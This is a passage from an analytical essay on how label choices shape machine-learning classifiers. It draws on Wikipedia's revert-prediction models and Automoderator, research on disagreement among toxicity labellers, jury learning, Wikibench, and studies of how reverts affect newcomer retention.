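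Besides their low cost, reverts are attractive because each is a decision an editor made while looking after an article, under that wiki's rules, including rules that nobody would think to put on a form. But the history records the decision far more reliably than the reason for it. Editors revert vandalism, but also unsourced claims, additions they disagree with and their own mistakes. Engineers exploring the data for Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create a multilingual model to predict reverts on Wikipedia* (2022) found a significant number of these self-reverts.

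Engineers can remove some of the noise by filtering out edit wars, in which editors repeatedly undo one another's changes. But this probably does little to correct the labels from disputes that end after one revert because a newcomer gave up. The newcomer's good edit stays in the data, labeled as bad, while the filter may remove an equally good edit by someone more persistent.

The label also depends on whether a patroller repairs an edit or reverts it. If one patroller fixes the newcomer's table and keeps her sentence, her edit enters the training data as acceptable, but if another patroller undoes the same edit, it enters as bad. A yes-or-no label cannot record a partial revert, as in a Wikimedia example where one editor adds two words and the next removes only one of them.

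Unnoticed errors cause the opposite mistake. If the wrong river length survives, the model learns that edits like it are fine.

In the Wikimedia Phabricator task *Baseline*, engineers tried to estimate how often reverts are mistaken by measuring how often editors reverse patrollers' reverts of suspected vandalism. They concluded that another editor contests roughly 3–5% of active editors' reverts. That count leaves out objections from anonymous users, people with fewer than 150 edits and the person whose edit the patroller had undone. Including them raised the figure to about 8–10%. Some of the extra objections will have come from vandals restoring their work, so leaving them out made sense for the engineers' purpose, but it also excluded most of the people with a legitimate grievance. Neither figure is an error rate, because newcomers may leave without contesting a mistaken revert.

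### Equal edits, unequal labels

Mistakes in the labels would matter less if they affected everyone equally. In an invented example, newcomers and veterans each make 1,000 edits of the same quality, but patrollers are quicker to undo the newcomers' edits.

| | Newcomers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits | 900 | 900 |
| Good edits that patrollers revert | 135 (15%) | 18 (2%) |
| Damaging edits | 100 | 100 |
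| Damaging edits that patrollers revert | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| All reverts | 225 (22.5%) | 78 (7.8%) |

A model with perfect foresight would give a score of 1 to every edit that somebody will revert and 0 to every other edit. Measured against its labels, it would make no mistakes. Measured against actual quality, its false positive rate would be 15% for newcomers and 2% for veterans. It would catch 90% of the newcomers' damaging edits but only 60% of the veterans'. Of the edits it flagged, 40% of the newcomers' would be damaging, compared with 77% of the veterans'.

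A more realistic model can tell good edits from damaging ones and newcomers from veterans, but it cannot predict which good edits an impatient patroller will revert. Log loss is then lowest when each edit's score equals the revert rate for its group, so every good newcomer edit gets 0.15 and every good veteran edit gets 0.02. Two people who make the same correction can therefore get different scores even when training works as intended.

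Suppose the engineers remove all information about the editor, and the text doesn't reveal any. Every good edit now gets the same score, 0.085, because patrollers revert 153 of the 1,800. But the average log loss on these edits rises from 0.26 to 0.29, so the model is now worse by the team's own measure. Testing on fresh edits would not expose the problem, because the same patrollers labeled those too.

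Real revert rates also differ between groups of users, as the engineers working on the multilingual model noted on Wikimedia Phabricator. Revert data alone can't show how much of a difference comes from worse edits and how much from harsher treatment. The language-agnostic model uses account age, number of previous edits and user group membership. In the draft model card, Wikimedia warns that this model may be biased against new and unregistered editors. The multilingual model was designed to reduce that bias, and Wikimedia recommends it for anonymous edits in the languages it covers.

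Editors' labels reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Halfaker and Geiger show that ORES's estimated probability that one edit was damaging rose from 6.1% to 8.8% when the author was treated as anonymous instead of registered. Since the volunteers who labeled edits could not see who had made them, their labels should reflect little of the patrollers' harsher treatment. The remaining gap may exist because anonymous edits do damage more often, though exempting trusted editors from review could have widened it.

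### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for this kind of problem, which Jacobs and Wallach (2019) bring to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status or the quality of an edit. Researchers infer it from what they can observe, and every such inference depends on assumptions. Construct validity is how well the resulting measure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The right-hand column applies each to reverts as a measure of damage.

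| Aspect | What to ask | Reverts as a measure of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since patrollers do revert vandalism |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No: it omits unnoticed errors and includes disputes and self-reverts |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures already known to be sound? | Blind labels from editors would be one comparison |
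| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | Probably the editor's standing |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in the measure? | One test is whether reverted claims fail a check against sources |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support sensible hypotheses about the construct? | If reverts fall as editors gain experience, the cause may be skill or leniency |
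| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Good newcomers may leave |

The table does not include accuracy on new examples, which machine-learning engineers usually look at first. Accuracy measures how well a model predicts the label, not whether the label is any good.

Basque Wikipedians chose a model's validity over its accuracy. They had labelled articles to train a model of article quality, but after a year of use they noticed that it gave too much weight to category links, the tags that sort articles by topic. Halfaker and Geiger report that the ORES team removed those features at the editors' request. The model's test statistics fell slightly, but editors said it now matched their understanding of quality better.

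Jacobs and Wallach worry most about people who stop distinguishing the construct from the measure. This happens easily. For example, Wikimedia's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* tells patrollers that the revert risk model predicts how likely an edit is "to require reverting". The model forecasts what patrollers will do, but this wording presents the forecast to those same patrollers as a judgement about what they ought to do.

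### Health costs and health needs

The best-known case of a mistaken target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use models to choose which patients with complex illnesses to enrol in programmes that give extra support. These programmes are meant for the patients who most need care, but many of the models predict the cost of care instead, because costs are already in the records.

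Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, and Jacobs and Wallach use their findings as a central example. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. If two patients each need $10,000 of treatment and one can obtain only $6,000 of it, a model of costs will rank that patient as less needy. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. One would expect Black patients to be over-represented, given the large racial health disparities in the United States. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in their health.

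The same mechanism operates on Wikipedia, but there it makes scores too high instead of too low. Black patients' scores are too low because they have less access to care, so they miss the help a high score would have brought. Wikipedia newcomers get scores that are too high because patrollers are less patient with them, and a high score brings scrutiny or a revert. In both cases the model may predict its target well.

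Obermeyer and colleagues could show the problem because they had information about patients' health that the model did not use. A similar check on Wikipedia would not be hard to design. Researchers could take several hundred edits with the same revert risk score, half by newcomers and half by veterans, and ask editors who cannot see the names which ones are damaging. If the editors judged fewer of the newcomers' edits to be damaging, the score would be penalising newcomers for something other than quality.

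### Vandalism by definition

The choice of proxy matters for evaluation as well as for training. The Wikimedia Foundation's Automoderator automatically reverts edits. *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* (Lo and Walton, 2024) explains that the tool relies on the predicted probability that someone will revert the edit. Each Wikipedia's community decides whether to request it, and administrators can adjust it or switch it off.

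To find out whether Automoderator reduces vandalism, the foundation needed to count vandalism in some way that did not depend on the same model. Its analysts began with a loose definition, which appears in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline* (2023), a task on who reverts vandalism. They then tightened it. In the final version, an edit counts as vandalism if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is an edit to an article.
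- Its author has made fewer than 15 edits, the first of them less than 48 hours ago, or is anonymous.
- A different editor reverted it within 12 hours.

Under this definition, an experienced editor cannot commit vandalism. Someone with 5,000 edits who replaces a biography with insults does not meet the second condition, and neither does someone who registers an account, makes one harmless edit and waits three days before vandalizing pages. But the newcomer who broke the table counts as a vandal once a patroller undoes her edit, because the definition has no condition about intent. It therefore drops the distinction between mistakes and vandalism that patrollers had asked for when they helped design the ORES form.

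The 12-hour limit also distorts measurements. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, analysts planned to use the definition to find the median time before someone reverts vandalism. That median cannot exceed 12 hours, because edits that last longer don't count as vandalism. They also wanted to measure the share of all vandalism that Automoderator catches. The total excludes a hoax that nobody notices for a month, so the tool's recall will look better than it is.

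How the analysts arrived at the definition is more worrying than any single condition. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Compare the revert risk scores with proposed criteria for vandalism* (2023), they wanted to avoid using revert risk scores to identify vandalism because Automoderator would be using those scores. They then compared their criteria with the scores and adopted stricter limits on edit count, account age and time to revert, which raised the median score of the edits that qualified. A definition chosen partly because it agrees with the model is no longer an independent test of the model. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated can give a false sense of security, and this looks like an example.

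The analysts rejected requiring a change of at least five bytes, even though it would have raised the median score further, because it eliminated many edits and because subtle vandalism can be smaller than that. They also needed a rule that a database query could apply to eleven Wikipedias, and if established editors rarely vandalise articles, leaving them out changes the totals very little. The rule they chose affects only which edits they count, not which edits Automoderator reverts. It is tolerable as a rough baseline, but it would be a poor basis for saying who vandalises Wikipedia or for judging how the tool treats newcomers.

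### Counting surviving words

Researchers have also measured an edit's quality by how long its words survive as others revise the article. This suits the newcomer better than a revert label does. If she adds twelve words and nine are still there ten revisions later, she gets most of the credit even though someone had to fix the table. The measure is also graded, so it can distinguish a useful edit from a merely harmless one.

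Judging editors by how long their words survive has other flaws. Words last a long time in articles that nobody reads. An editor who deletes a libel gets no credit because they added no words, and one who corrects a wrong date gets very little. Good prose on a fast-moving news story may be replaced within hours because the facts have changed. Survival also depends on other editors' decisions, so if they are quicker to rewrite newcomers' work, the measure has the same bias as one based on reverts.

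Labels from past behaviour can still be better than labels from people who fill in forms. In *Automatically Labeling Low Quality Content on Wikipedia*, Asthana, Tobar Thommel and colleagues (2021) wanted to find sentences that need improvement. They sorted past edits by purpose, such as adding a citation, and used each sentence as it stood before the edit as an example of one that needed that improvement. These labels worked better than labels from paid crowdworkers, probably largely because the behaviour was so specific. An editor who adds a citation shows fairly clearly what the sentence lacked. Reverts could likewise become more informative labels if engineers used only those whose edit summaries give vandalism as the reason. But they would lose every revert that came without an explanation, and they would still be relying on the patroller's judgment that the edit was vandalism.

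## Whose judgement does a label record when people disagree?

In the Albanian campaign for ORES, one volunteer judged each edit, so every label recorded one person's opinion. Teams that build classifiers for toxic (hateful, abusive or otherwise offensive) comments usually pay several crowdworkers to judge each comment. Most teams then combine the answers into a training label by majority vote and discard the individual answers.

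### Combining the votes

Suppose a fifth of the labellers belong to the group that a comment targets. All of them call it toxic, and three in ten of the others agree. The share who object is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

so the majority label is "not toxic", although every labeller from the targeted group objected. Majority vote is a choice about whose view counts. Other rules would give other results, because log loss is lowest when the score equals the share of "toxic" labels among comments of the same kind.

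| What the team trains on | Score the classifier approaches for such comments |
|---|---|
| Majority label from the whole pool | 0 |
| Majority label from five labellers picked at random | 0.39 |
| Every individual vote | 0.44 |
| "Toxic" if any of five random labellers objects | 0.94 |
| Votes of the targeted group only | 1 |

If a model is trained on the pool's majority label, a comment that a minority objects to looks the same in training as one that nobody minded, and no threshold can separate them afterwards. Training on individual votes instead makes the score approach the share of people who object, so a platform that wants to act on comments that at least 40% of people object to can set its threshold at 0.4.

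When panels are small, the label on any one comment depends heavily on who happened to judge it. About a third of random panels of five contain nobody from the targeted group. Across thousands of similar comments, this variation between panels preserves some of the disagreement, so the score approaches 0.39 rather than 0. With 101 labellers per comment, it would approach about 0.11. Under majority vote, adding labellers makes each label more repeatable but makes the minority's view harder to recover.

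Even a score of 0.44 doesn't show who objected. A comment that 44% of every group finds mildly rude would get the same score as one that the whole targeted group finds toxic. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) therefore built a model that identifies which group a text targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it, even when they are a small part of the labelling pool. Their approach is close to the one in the last row of the table.

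### Who finds what toxic

Such disagreement is common. In the data for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), labellers disagreed in some respect on 85% of the comments.

Some of the disagreement follows dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. From each tweet's vocabulary they estimated the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35). A classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in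 white-aligned English. Crowdworkers had judged all these tweets inoffensive, so the classifier's errors add to any bias in the labels themselves. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias with five sets of Twitter data.

Sap's team also tested whether information about a tweet's author would change labellers' judgements. They gave 1,351 tweets to new crowdworkers and asked whether each could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when the workers saw only the text. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the result complicates the case for hiding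 an editor's identity to reduce bias, as Wiki Labels did, because information about the author made these labellers more lenient towards the group at risk.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied labellers' beliefs as well as their identities. They had 641 people rate the same 15 posts, and another 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Participants also answered questions about their views on topics such as free speech and race. Among the 641, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57). The labeller's race mattered much less. Black participants rated the offensiveness of these posts at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants at 3.59. For posts in African American English, the researchers had expected white labellers to give harsher ratings but found no detectable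 difference. The correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism for these posts was only 0.09. A team that recruits labellers by race alone may therefore change its labels less than it hopes.

Both studies also examined Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit provides to publishers and platforms. In 2019 it gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in African American English, a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". In the 2021 study, its scores for anti-Black posts correlated slightly better with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with other people's ratings (0.17). That difference is suggestive at most (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot.

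According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, people recommend general-purpose language models as the replacement. The error rates from 2019 and 2021 describe older classifiers and shouldn't be read as estimates for these newer systems. People still disagree, though, and anyone who checks whether a language model has applied a policy correctly needs somebody's judgement to check it against. Perspective's labels will also have some influence after the service closes, because researchers used its scores to filter training text and evaluate language models.

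### Accuracy when every opinion counts

If labellers disagree this much, a classifier can score very well against majority labels and still make decisions that many people reject. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured this difference in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*.

They first had to separate real disagreement from carelessness, using comments that the same person had labelled twice. If people depart from their usual answer with probability *p*, two answers from one person differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In one band of contested comments, the answers differed 29.1% of the time, which makes *p* about 0.18. Removing that much noise turns a 6–4 vote for "toxic" into a split of roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains. Across the whole Jigsaw dataset, *p* averaged 0.12, which is within the 6% to 20% range that Keswani and colleagues found in 2025 when they repeated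 questions about kidney allocation.

Gordon's team then imagined a classifier that always gives the majority label. It would be perfect by the usual test, but compared with the labellers' individual opinions, its precision was 77% and its recall 49%, so about half of the individual judgements of "toxic" were about comments that the majority had labelled acceptable.

People usually quote this work for a fall from 0.95 to 0.73 in ROC AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one. A coin toss would get 0.5. The best published models reached about 0.95 on majority labels, while the imaginary perfect classifier reached only 0.73 on individual opinions. A real classifier could exceed 0.73 by scoring each comment according to the share of people who object to it, because the imaginary one answers only yes or no. Gordon and colleagues reply,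 in effect, that a platform must eventually remove the comment or leave it up, and that somebody will disagree either way. The correction was small for tasks with less disagreement. For example, the same kind of imaginary classifier was still 99.7% accurate at telling apart the meanings of ambiguous words.

### Jury learning

If a single decision can't satisfy everyone, a designer can at least decide openly whose opinions it should follow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier around this idea in *Jury Learning*.

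1. The team starts with a dataset that keeps each labeller's answers, along with facts such as gender, race and political affiliation. Theirs had 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 people.
2. It trains a model to predict how each individual labeller would rate a new comment. The model works much like a film recommender, and combines what it has learned about the text, the person and the groups the person belongs to.
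3. Whoever runs the classifier specifies a jury, for example twelve seats of which six go to women.
4. The software picks labellers at random to fill the seats, predicts their ratings, and averages them or counts votes.
5. It repeats the draw 100 times and returns the verdict of the median jury, together with the spread of results.

For the 44% comment, a jury that mirrored the labelling pool would have about two seats for the targeted group. Only about 15% of such juries would reach the seven votes needed for "toxic". With five seats for the group, 67% would, and the verdict would change. The software can search for the smallest change in a jury that reverses its verdict, so a moderator could learn that this decision depends on three seats. The jury can also vary by subject, with more seats for women when a comment is about women.

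Predicting individuals worked considerably better than predicting groups. On the 0-to-4 scale, a standard classifier missed individual labellers' ratings by an average of 0.90 points. A version given only the labellers' groups missed by 0.81, and the full model, which predicts individuals, missed by 0.61. This fits the finding that a labeller's race predicts their ratings only weakly. It also suggests that filling jury seats by demographic category is a crude way to choose opinions, even though the model that predicts the jurors' ratings is not crude.

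To see what people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord, to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. Of the people who labelled the original data, 74% were white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members, and on average they reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve more contested comments.

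Some of the reversals in that 13.6% may come from the change of model, because the researchers compared the juries with a different kind of model, not with a jury that mirrored the original labellers. They also did not ask members of a real community whether they preferred the new decisions. The study does show that moderators, when asked, choose a very different group of people from the one they would have got by default.

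### Labelling by discussion

Jurors in this system never meet, and their "votes" are predictions, which is a drawback when people disagree because one of them has missed something. Wikipedians usually settle such disagreements by talking, and *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a labelling tool that lets them do so.

Wikibench adds a small form to the page on which patrollers already compare the two versions of an article. An editor answers the same two questions as in Wiki Labels, about damage and good faith, and can add a note or report low confidence. Only that editor can change this individual label. The tool also keeps a shared "primary" label, which starts as whatever the first person entered. Anyone can then change it or dispute it on a discussion page. The software never counts votes to set the primary label, because Wikipedia's rule is that "polling is not a substitute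 for discussion".

Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. One editor couldn't see why anyone would call a photograph of a Southeast Asian coffee damaging, until a colleague from Singapore pointed out that the company logo made it a copyright violation. A majority vote might well have overruled the one person who knew. In another case, the editors couldn't agree whether adding links to a paragraph already full of links was damaging, so they rewrote the definition of "damaging" for the whole project. Labellers would now compare the article after the edit with the article before it, not with what the editor could have done instead, and would choose "not damaging" if it was no worse. The label for the newcomer who reported the reopened bridge and broke the table would then depend on whether the article was better on balance.

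The individual labels remain useful after a discussion ends. If editors disagree but report low confidence, the edit is probably ambiguous. If they disagree and all report high confidence, they probably have different standards, and a designer should not treat the minority as mistaken.

To check the primary labels, Kuo's team took 33 edits on which Wikibench and the older Wiki Labels data differed, and asked five other editors to reach a consensus from scratch. Their conclusions tended to match Wikibench. The team then compared ORES with the revert risk model on the 757 edits, and ORES did better, with a ROC AUC of 0.84 against 0.79. The foundation's documentation reports that the revert risk model is better at predicting reverts. Each model did better on the kind of judgement it had learned from, so which one is more accurate depends on whose judgement is used as the standard. In one case,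 the revert risk model correctly predicted that an edit would be reverted, but the edit had removed vandalism and it was the vandal who reverted it.

The comparison is preliminary. The edits were those patrollers happened to be checking, and 61% were damaging, a far higher share than on Wikipedia as a whole. Halfaker, who led the work on ORES, is also a co-author. The set of 757 edits is large enough to test a model but small for training one, since ORES's English model used more than 19,000.

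ORES-Inspect helps editors look for mistakes made by ORES, a model already in use (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024). An editor first filters 35.6 million edits from 2019, for instance to those by newcomers. The editor then chooses between "unexpected reverts", which ORES scored as fine but somebody undid, and "unexpected consensus", which ORES scored as damaging but nobody reverted within a year. The editor labels some of these edits, looks for a pattern and takes it to the developers. Levonian and colleagues hope this will replace complaints based on a single bad prediction, though they had not yet published any audits.

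The design saves a lot of work, because most edits on which ORES and the patrollers agree are presumably uncontroversial. But it also hides the mistakes they share. If ORES flags a newcomer's good edit and a patroller reverts it, the edit falls into neither category, so an auditor looking for unfairness to newcomers will not see it.

### Who picks the jury?

One objection to jury learning is that it moves the problem without solving it, because whoever chooses the jurors can produce almost any verdict. Gordon and colleagues concede that a designer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They also worry that a platform could blame the jury for the platform's own decisions. The data also limit who can be chosen. Some moderators asked for more jurors with a particular combination of characteristics than the dataset contained, and the researchers had to leave those seats out.

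*Jury Learning* argues that every classifier trained on people's labels already has a jury, usually whoever signed up for the labelling work. Its method makes the choice of jury visible, so people can argue about it. The paper proposes that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let the public try alternatives, and compares this to the right of parties in American trials to challenge the exclusion of jurors.

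The reply is partly persuasive. A published jury is easier to criticise than an anonymous pool that was 74% white because nobody had thought about its makeup. But this helps only if the platform publishes the jury, and publishing it doesn't settle what the right jury would be. In the example above, the comment stays up if the targeted group has four seats and comes down if it has five. The method gives no reason to prefer either number, and people who disagree about the comment will probably disagree about the seats too.

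With Wikibench, the jury is whoever chooses to take part, which brings its own bias. The reasons for each label are public, and one participant feared that less established editors would follow the "big guys" once they could see who had voted for what. All twelve participants had patrolling experience, and even the least active had made about 900 edits.

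## Can editor motivation be made part of an objective?

The labels in Wikibench, like reverts, describe edits, not the motivation of the people who made them. A broken table, for example, doesn't show whether the editor who broke it will come back. Motivation also takes weeks or months to show, whereas a patroller needs a score within seconds. A patroller who wants to be considerate has to know how a revert would change a newcomer's motivation, which is harder to find out than how motivated the newcomer was beforehand. The editing history doesn't show this directly, because it doesn't record what the same newcomer would have done if the patroller had left the edit alone.

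### What happens to people after a revert

Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, compared 200,000 reverted edits to English Wikipedia with 200,000 that were not reverted, each by a different registered user. They excluded self-reverts and apparent vandalism, then measured how each person's activity changed between the week before the edit and each of the four weeks after it, in standard deviations of that person's day-to-day activity. In the first week, activity rose by about 0.3 standard deviations among people whose edits stood and fell by about 0.1 among those whose edits were reverted. Reverted editors also had roughly half the odds of still editing eight weeks later.

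The drop lasted longest for beginners. Editors with more than a year on the site caught up with their peers within two weeks, but those with less than a month took more than four. The reverter's experience mattered too. People reverted by another beginner recovered within two weeks, while those reverted by a veteran had still not recovered after four.

The people who stayed did better work by the usual measures. The share of their edits that others reverted fell by about 4 percentage points, from a base of 11%. Some of this drop came from caution, because they also made smaller changes. To estimate the net effect, the researchers multiplied the words a person added each day by the number of revisions those words survived. This measure rose more after a revert than without one, even counting those who had left. Halfaker and colleagues concluded that reverting is healthy for Wikipedia overall.

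That conclusion depends on a four-week window, so losing a newcomer who might have edited for ten years counts as losing only four weeks' words. The comparison also does not show that reverts caused either change. People whose edits get reverted may have been less committed to begin with, and the researchers suggest that veterans may be better at spotting unconstructive editors and chasing them away. Some of the improvement may also be a statistical effect, since people sampled at a bad moment tend to do better afterwards even if they have learned nothing.

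A second study, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), dealt with part of this problem. Two researchers and three Wikipedians read the first edits of newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. They sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people damaging articles for fun, people trying but failing to help, and people making valuable contributions. The last two groups counted as desirable. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers with a reverted edit in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. An influx of vandals can't explain these changes, because desirable newcomers made up a roughly steady share of all newcomers from 2006 on.

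A rough calculation suggests that those reverts explain less than a quarter of the fall in survival. If no newcomer ever came back after a revert and the others stayed at a constant rate, the extra reverts would have lowered survival from 25.6% to about 22.3%. Later reverts, deleted articles and warning messages may account for more of the fall. The study's statistical model also shows survival declining over the years for reasons unrelated to reverts.

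Among the 1,708 desirable newcomers, those reverted in their first session had about 40% lower odds of staying. The odds were much lower still when the revert was made with an automated or semi-automated tool, but this estimate is so imprecise (p = 0.047) that the additional effect could be anything from almost nothing to almost total. The evidence that reverts discourage good newcomers is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that tools make this worse is weaker than people often assume.

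### Good faith, weighted errors and retention

The good-faith score in ORES is the most direct attempt to bring the newcomer's side into a model, but it estimates the editor's intent and does not predict how she will react to a revert. Patrollers can also use the score unkindly. One developer told Smith and colleagues that hunting vandals and coaching beginners require different mindsets, and that people who switch between them can become impatient with good-faith editors. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Figure out how to measure the impact of edit review improvements*, a staff member remarks that most people who use a related filter for finding newcomers' edits do it "so they can shoot newcomers down". This is an anecdote, but it illustrates how a signal meant to protect people can also help others target them.

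A team could instead weight false positives on newcomers more heavily than other errors. That protects newcomers whose edits are good, but not the woman who reported the reopened bridge, because her edit broke a table and a flag on it is correct. A revert may still discourage her as much as it would someone who had made no mistake. The extra weight is also the same whether a flag leads to a friendly repair or an instant revert, although the difference probably matters a lot to her.

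Retention, the share of newcomers who come back, is closer to what people mean by motivation. Nobody knows it when an edit arrives, so it works better for evaluating a tool than for scoring an edit. Teams also have to define it first. In the same discussion about edit review, one person defined a retained newcomer as someone who makes at least five edits in each of their first two months, another as anyone who returns for a second session, and a third as someone who edits again two to six months after their first edit. The longer measures are probably more meaningful, but a team that uses them waits half a year to learn whether a change worked. Participants also suggested short surveys, because a newcomer who feels welcome may not edit any more often. The foundation closed the task without doing the analysis because it lacked staff time.

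Retention has other weaknesses as an objective. It counts a persistent vandal as a success, so a team must separately decide which newcomers it wants to keep. Retention is also low and noisy. If 6.8% of newcomers normally return, an experiment needs about 9,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 7.9%.

### Estimating the effect of a revert

A model could also estimate what a revert does to later activity. ORES and the revert risk models contain nothing of the kind, but the quantity is simple to write down:

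effect(*x*) = E[activity after a revert | *x*] − E[activity after a repair | *x*]

Here *x* is everything known before the patroller acts, such as the content of the edit and the age of the account. E[… | *x*] is the average over people with the same *x*. Activity could be the number of good edits in the next six months, with zero for anyone who has left. The formula must specify the alternative to a revert, because repairing an edit, ignoring it and reverting it a day later may all have different effects.

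The estimate can then inform the choice between reverting and repairing a damaging edit. Both remove the damage, but a repair takes longer. Suppose it takes four extra minutes, and a revert loses half a future good edit on average (an effect of −0.5). Repairing is worthwhile if the platform values a future good edit at more than 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 minutes of a patroller's time. No data can determine how many minutes a good edit is worth, so the platform must make that value judgement even if the model is perfect.

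Predicting who will leave doesn't show whom a repair would help most. Suppose one newcomer has a 5% chance of returning after a revert and 8% after a repair, while another has a 30% chance after a revert and 55% after a repair. An ordinary model of departures would identify the first as more at risk. But a repair raises the first newcomer's chance of returning by only 3 percentage points, compared with 25 for the second, so a patroller with time for one repair would keep more editors by helping the second.

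To fit such a model, researchers need records of edits, how patrollers responded and what the editors did later, including editors who stopped editing. Wikipedia has most of these records, but they don't allow a fair comparison because patrollers choose whom to revert and may respond to things the records don't contain. The cleanest solution is to randomise. For edits that are probably damaging but well meant, a tool could delay a random selection of flags by a few hours, or suggest a repair to randomly chosen patrollers. The study would have to be large because each kind of newcomer for whom the model makes a separate estimate needs its own sample.

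Automoderator, the Wikimedia tool that automatically reverts edits, is an easier source of evidence. It reverts only edits that score above a threshold, so researchers could compare newcomers whose edits scored just above it with those whose edits scored just below. The two groups should be similar except for the automatic revert. However, the comparison is valid only near the threshold, and many of the newcomers Wikipedia most wants to keep probably make edits that score well below it.

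Even a reliable estimate of how each newcomer would react to a revert would raise a question of fairness. A revert can do little measurable harm to somebody who was unlikely to return anyway. A tool that asks patrollers to be patient where patience has the most effect would therefore favor them least in groups that already tend to leave, perhaps because Wikipedia has treated them badly. It would also treat two people who made the same mistake differently because one seemed more resilient. A platform can avoid much of this by using the average effect to choose one policy for everybody, such as waiting before reverting any good-faith edit, instead of predicting each newcomer's reaction.

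### Slower reverts and human contact

A policy of that kind changes the work around the model and can leave the model unchanged. Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels at which designers can act on a value: the algorithm, the interface through which people see its scores, and the work process that determines who does what and when. Much of what their interviewees said about motivation concerns the work process.

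Timing is the clearest example. One volunteer developer objected that good-faith editors learn their work is gone "a few seconds later" and suggested dealing with such cases afterwards. At worst, he thought, somebody might see a syntax error for half an hour, or perhaps a day. He called the present approach "very reactive and very combative". *The Rise and Decline* reports a similar speed for ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism, which had a median response time of five seconds. But ClueBot NG catches only the most blatant cases, so a delay would matter more for the reverts that people make with tools such as Huggle.

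The developer's argument is convincing for the broken table, but much less so for a false accusation against a living person, which Wikipedia's policy requires editors to remove at once. A queue could address both concerns by holding back only edits that are probably well meant and do little harm while they stay up. That requires a good-faith score, which many wikis do not have. Delay doesn't always help new editors, either. A newer editor in the same interviews complained that article drafts wait months for a review. Unlike an edit that stays live for a day, a draft waiting in a queue doesn't let its author see that she has contributed something.

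The interviewees asked for notice of automatic reverts and a way to appeal to a person, and newcomers do try to discuss these reverts. Halfaker and colleagues counted 2,250 occasions on which newcomers tried to start a discussion after a bot reverted them, but none of the major bots could reply. Experienced editors who reverted newcomers by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while those who used Huggle replied only 7% of the time on average. Huggle users may deal with more vandals, who deserve fewer replies. But editors who used Twinkle, another tool for quick reverts, replied 53% of the time, so fast tools don't necessarily prevent discussion.

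Even the wording of a message may matter. In *Etiquette in Wikipedia*, Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk (2012) had Huggle choose randomly between its standard first warning and versions that were shorter, friendlier or both. Newcomers who got the new versions kept up more of their activity over the next three days. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the studies of reverts. But the main comparisons involved only 26 to 44 people per group, and the researchers chose the three-day window because it often showed the largest effect. They also excluded anyone who was later blocked. The size of the effect is therefore unreliable, but the idea deserves a larger trial.

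### Prompting authors before they publish

Helping newcomers before anybody sees their edit can also spare them a revert. Reference Check, which the Wikimedia Foundation added to Wikipedia's visual editor, appears when a less experienced editor tries to publish more than 50 new characters without a source. The editor can add a reference or decline and give a reason. Reference Check would have prompted the newcomer for a source about the bridge, but it would not have detected the table.

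*Reference Check AB Test Analysis* (Neisler, 2024) reports an experiment on 11 Wikipedias from February to April 2024. The software assigned half of the users to a group that could see the Reference Check prompt. The analysis covered unregistered users and people with up to 100 edits. Among edits that added content, the share that included a new reference and survived for 48 hours rose from 19% to 42.4%. Among edits that qualified for the prompt, the revert rate fell from 25.6% to 23.4%.

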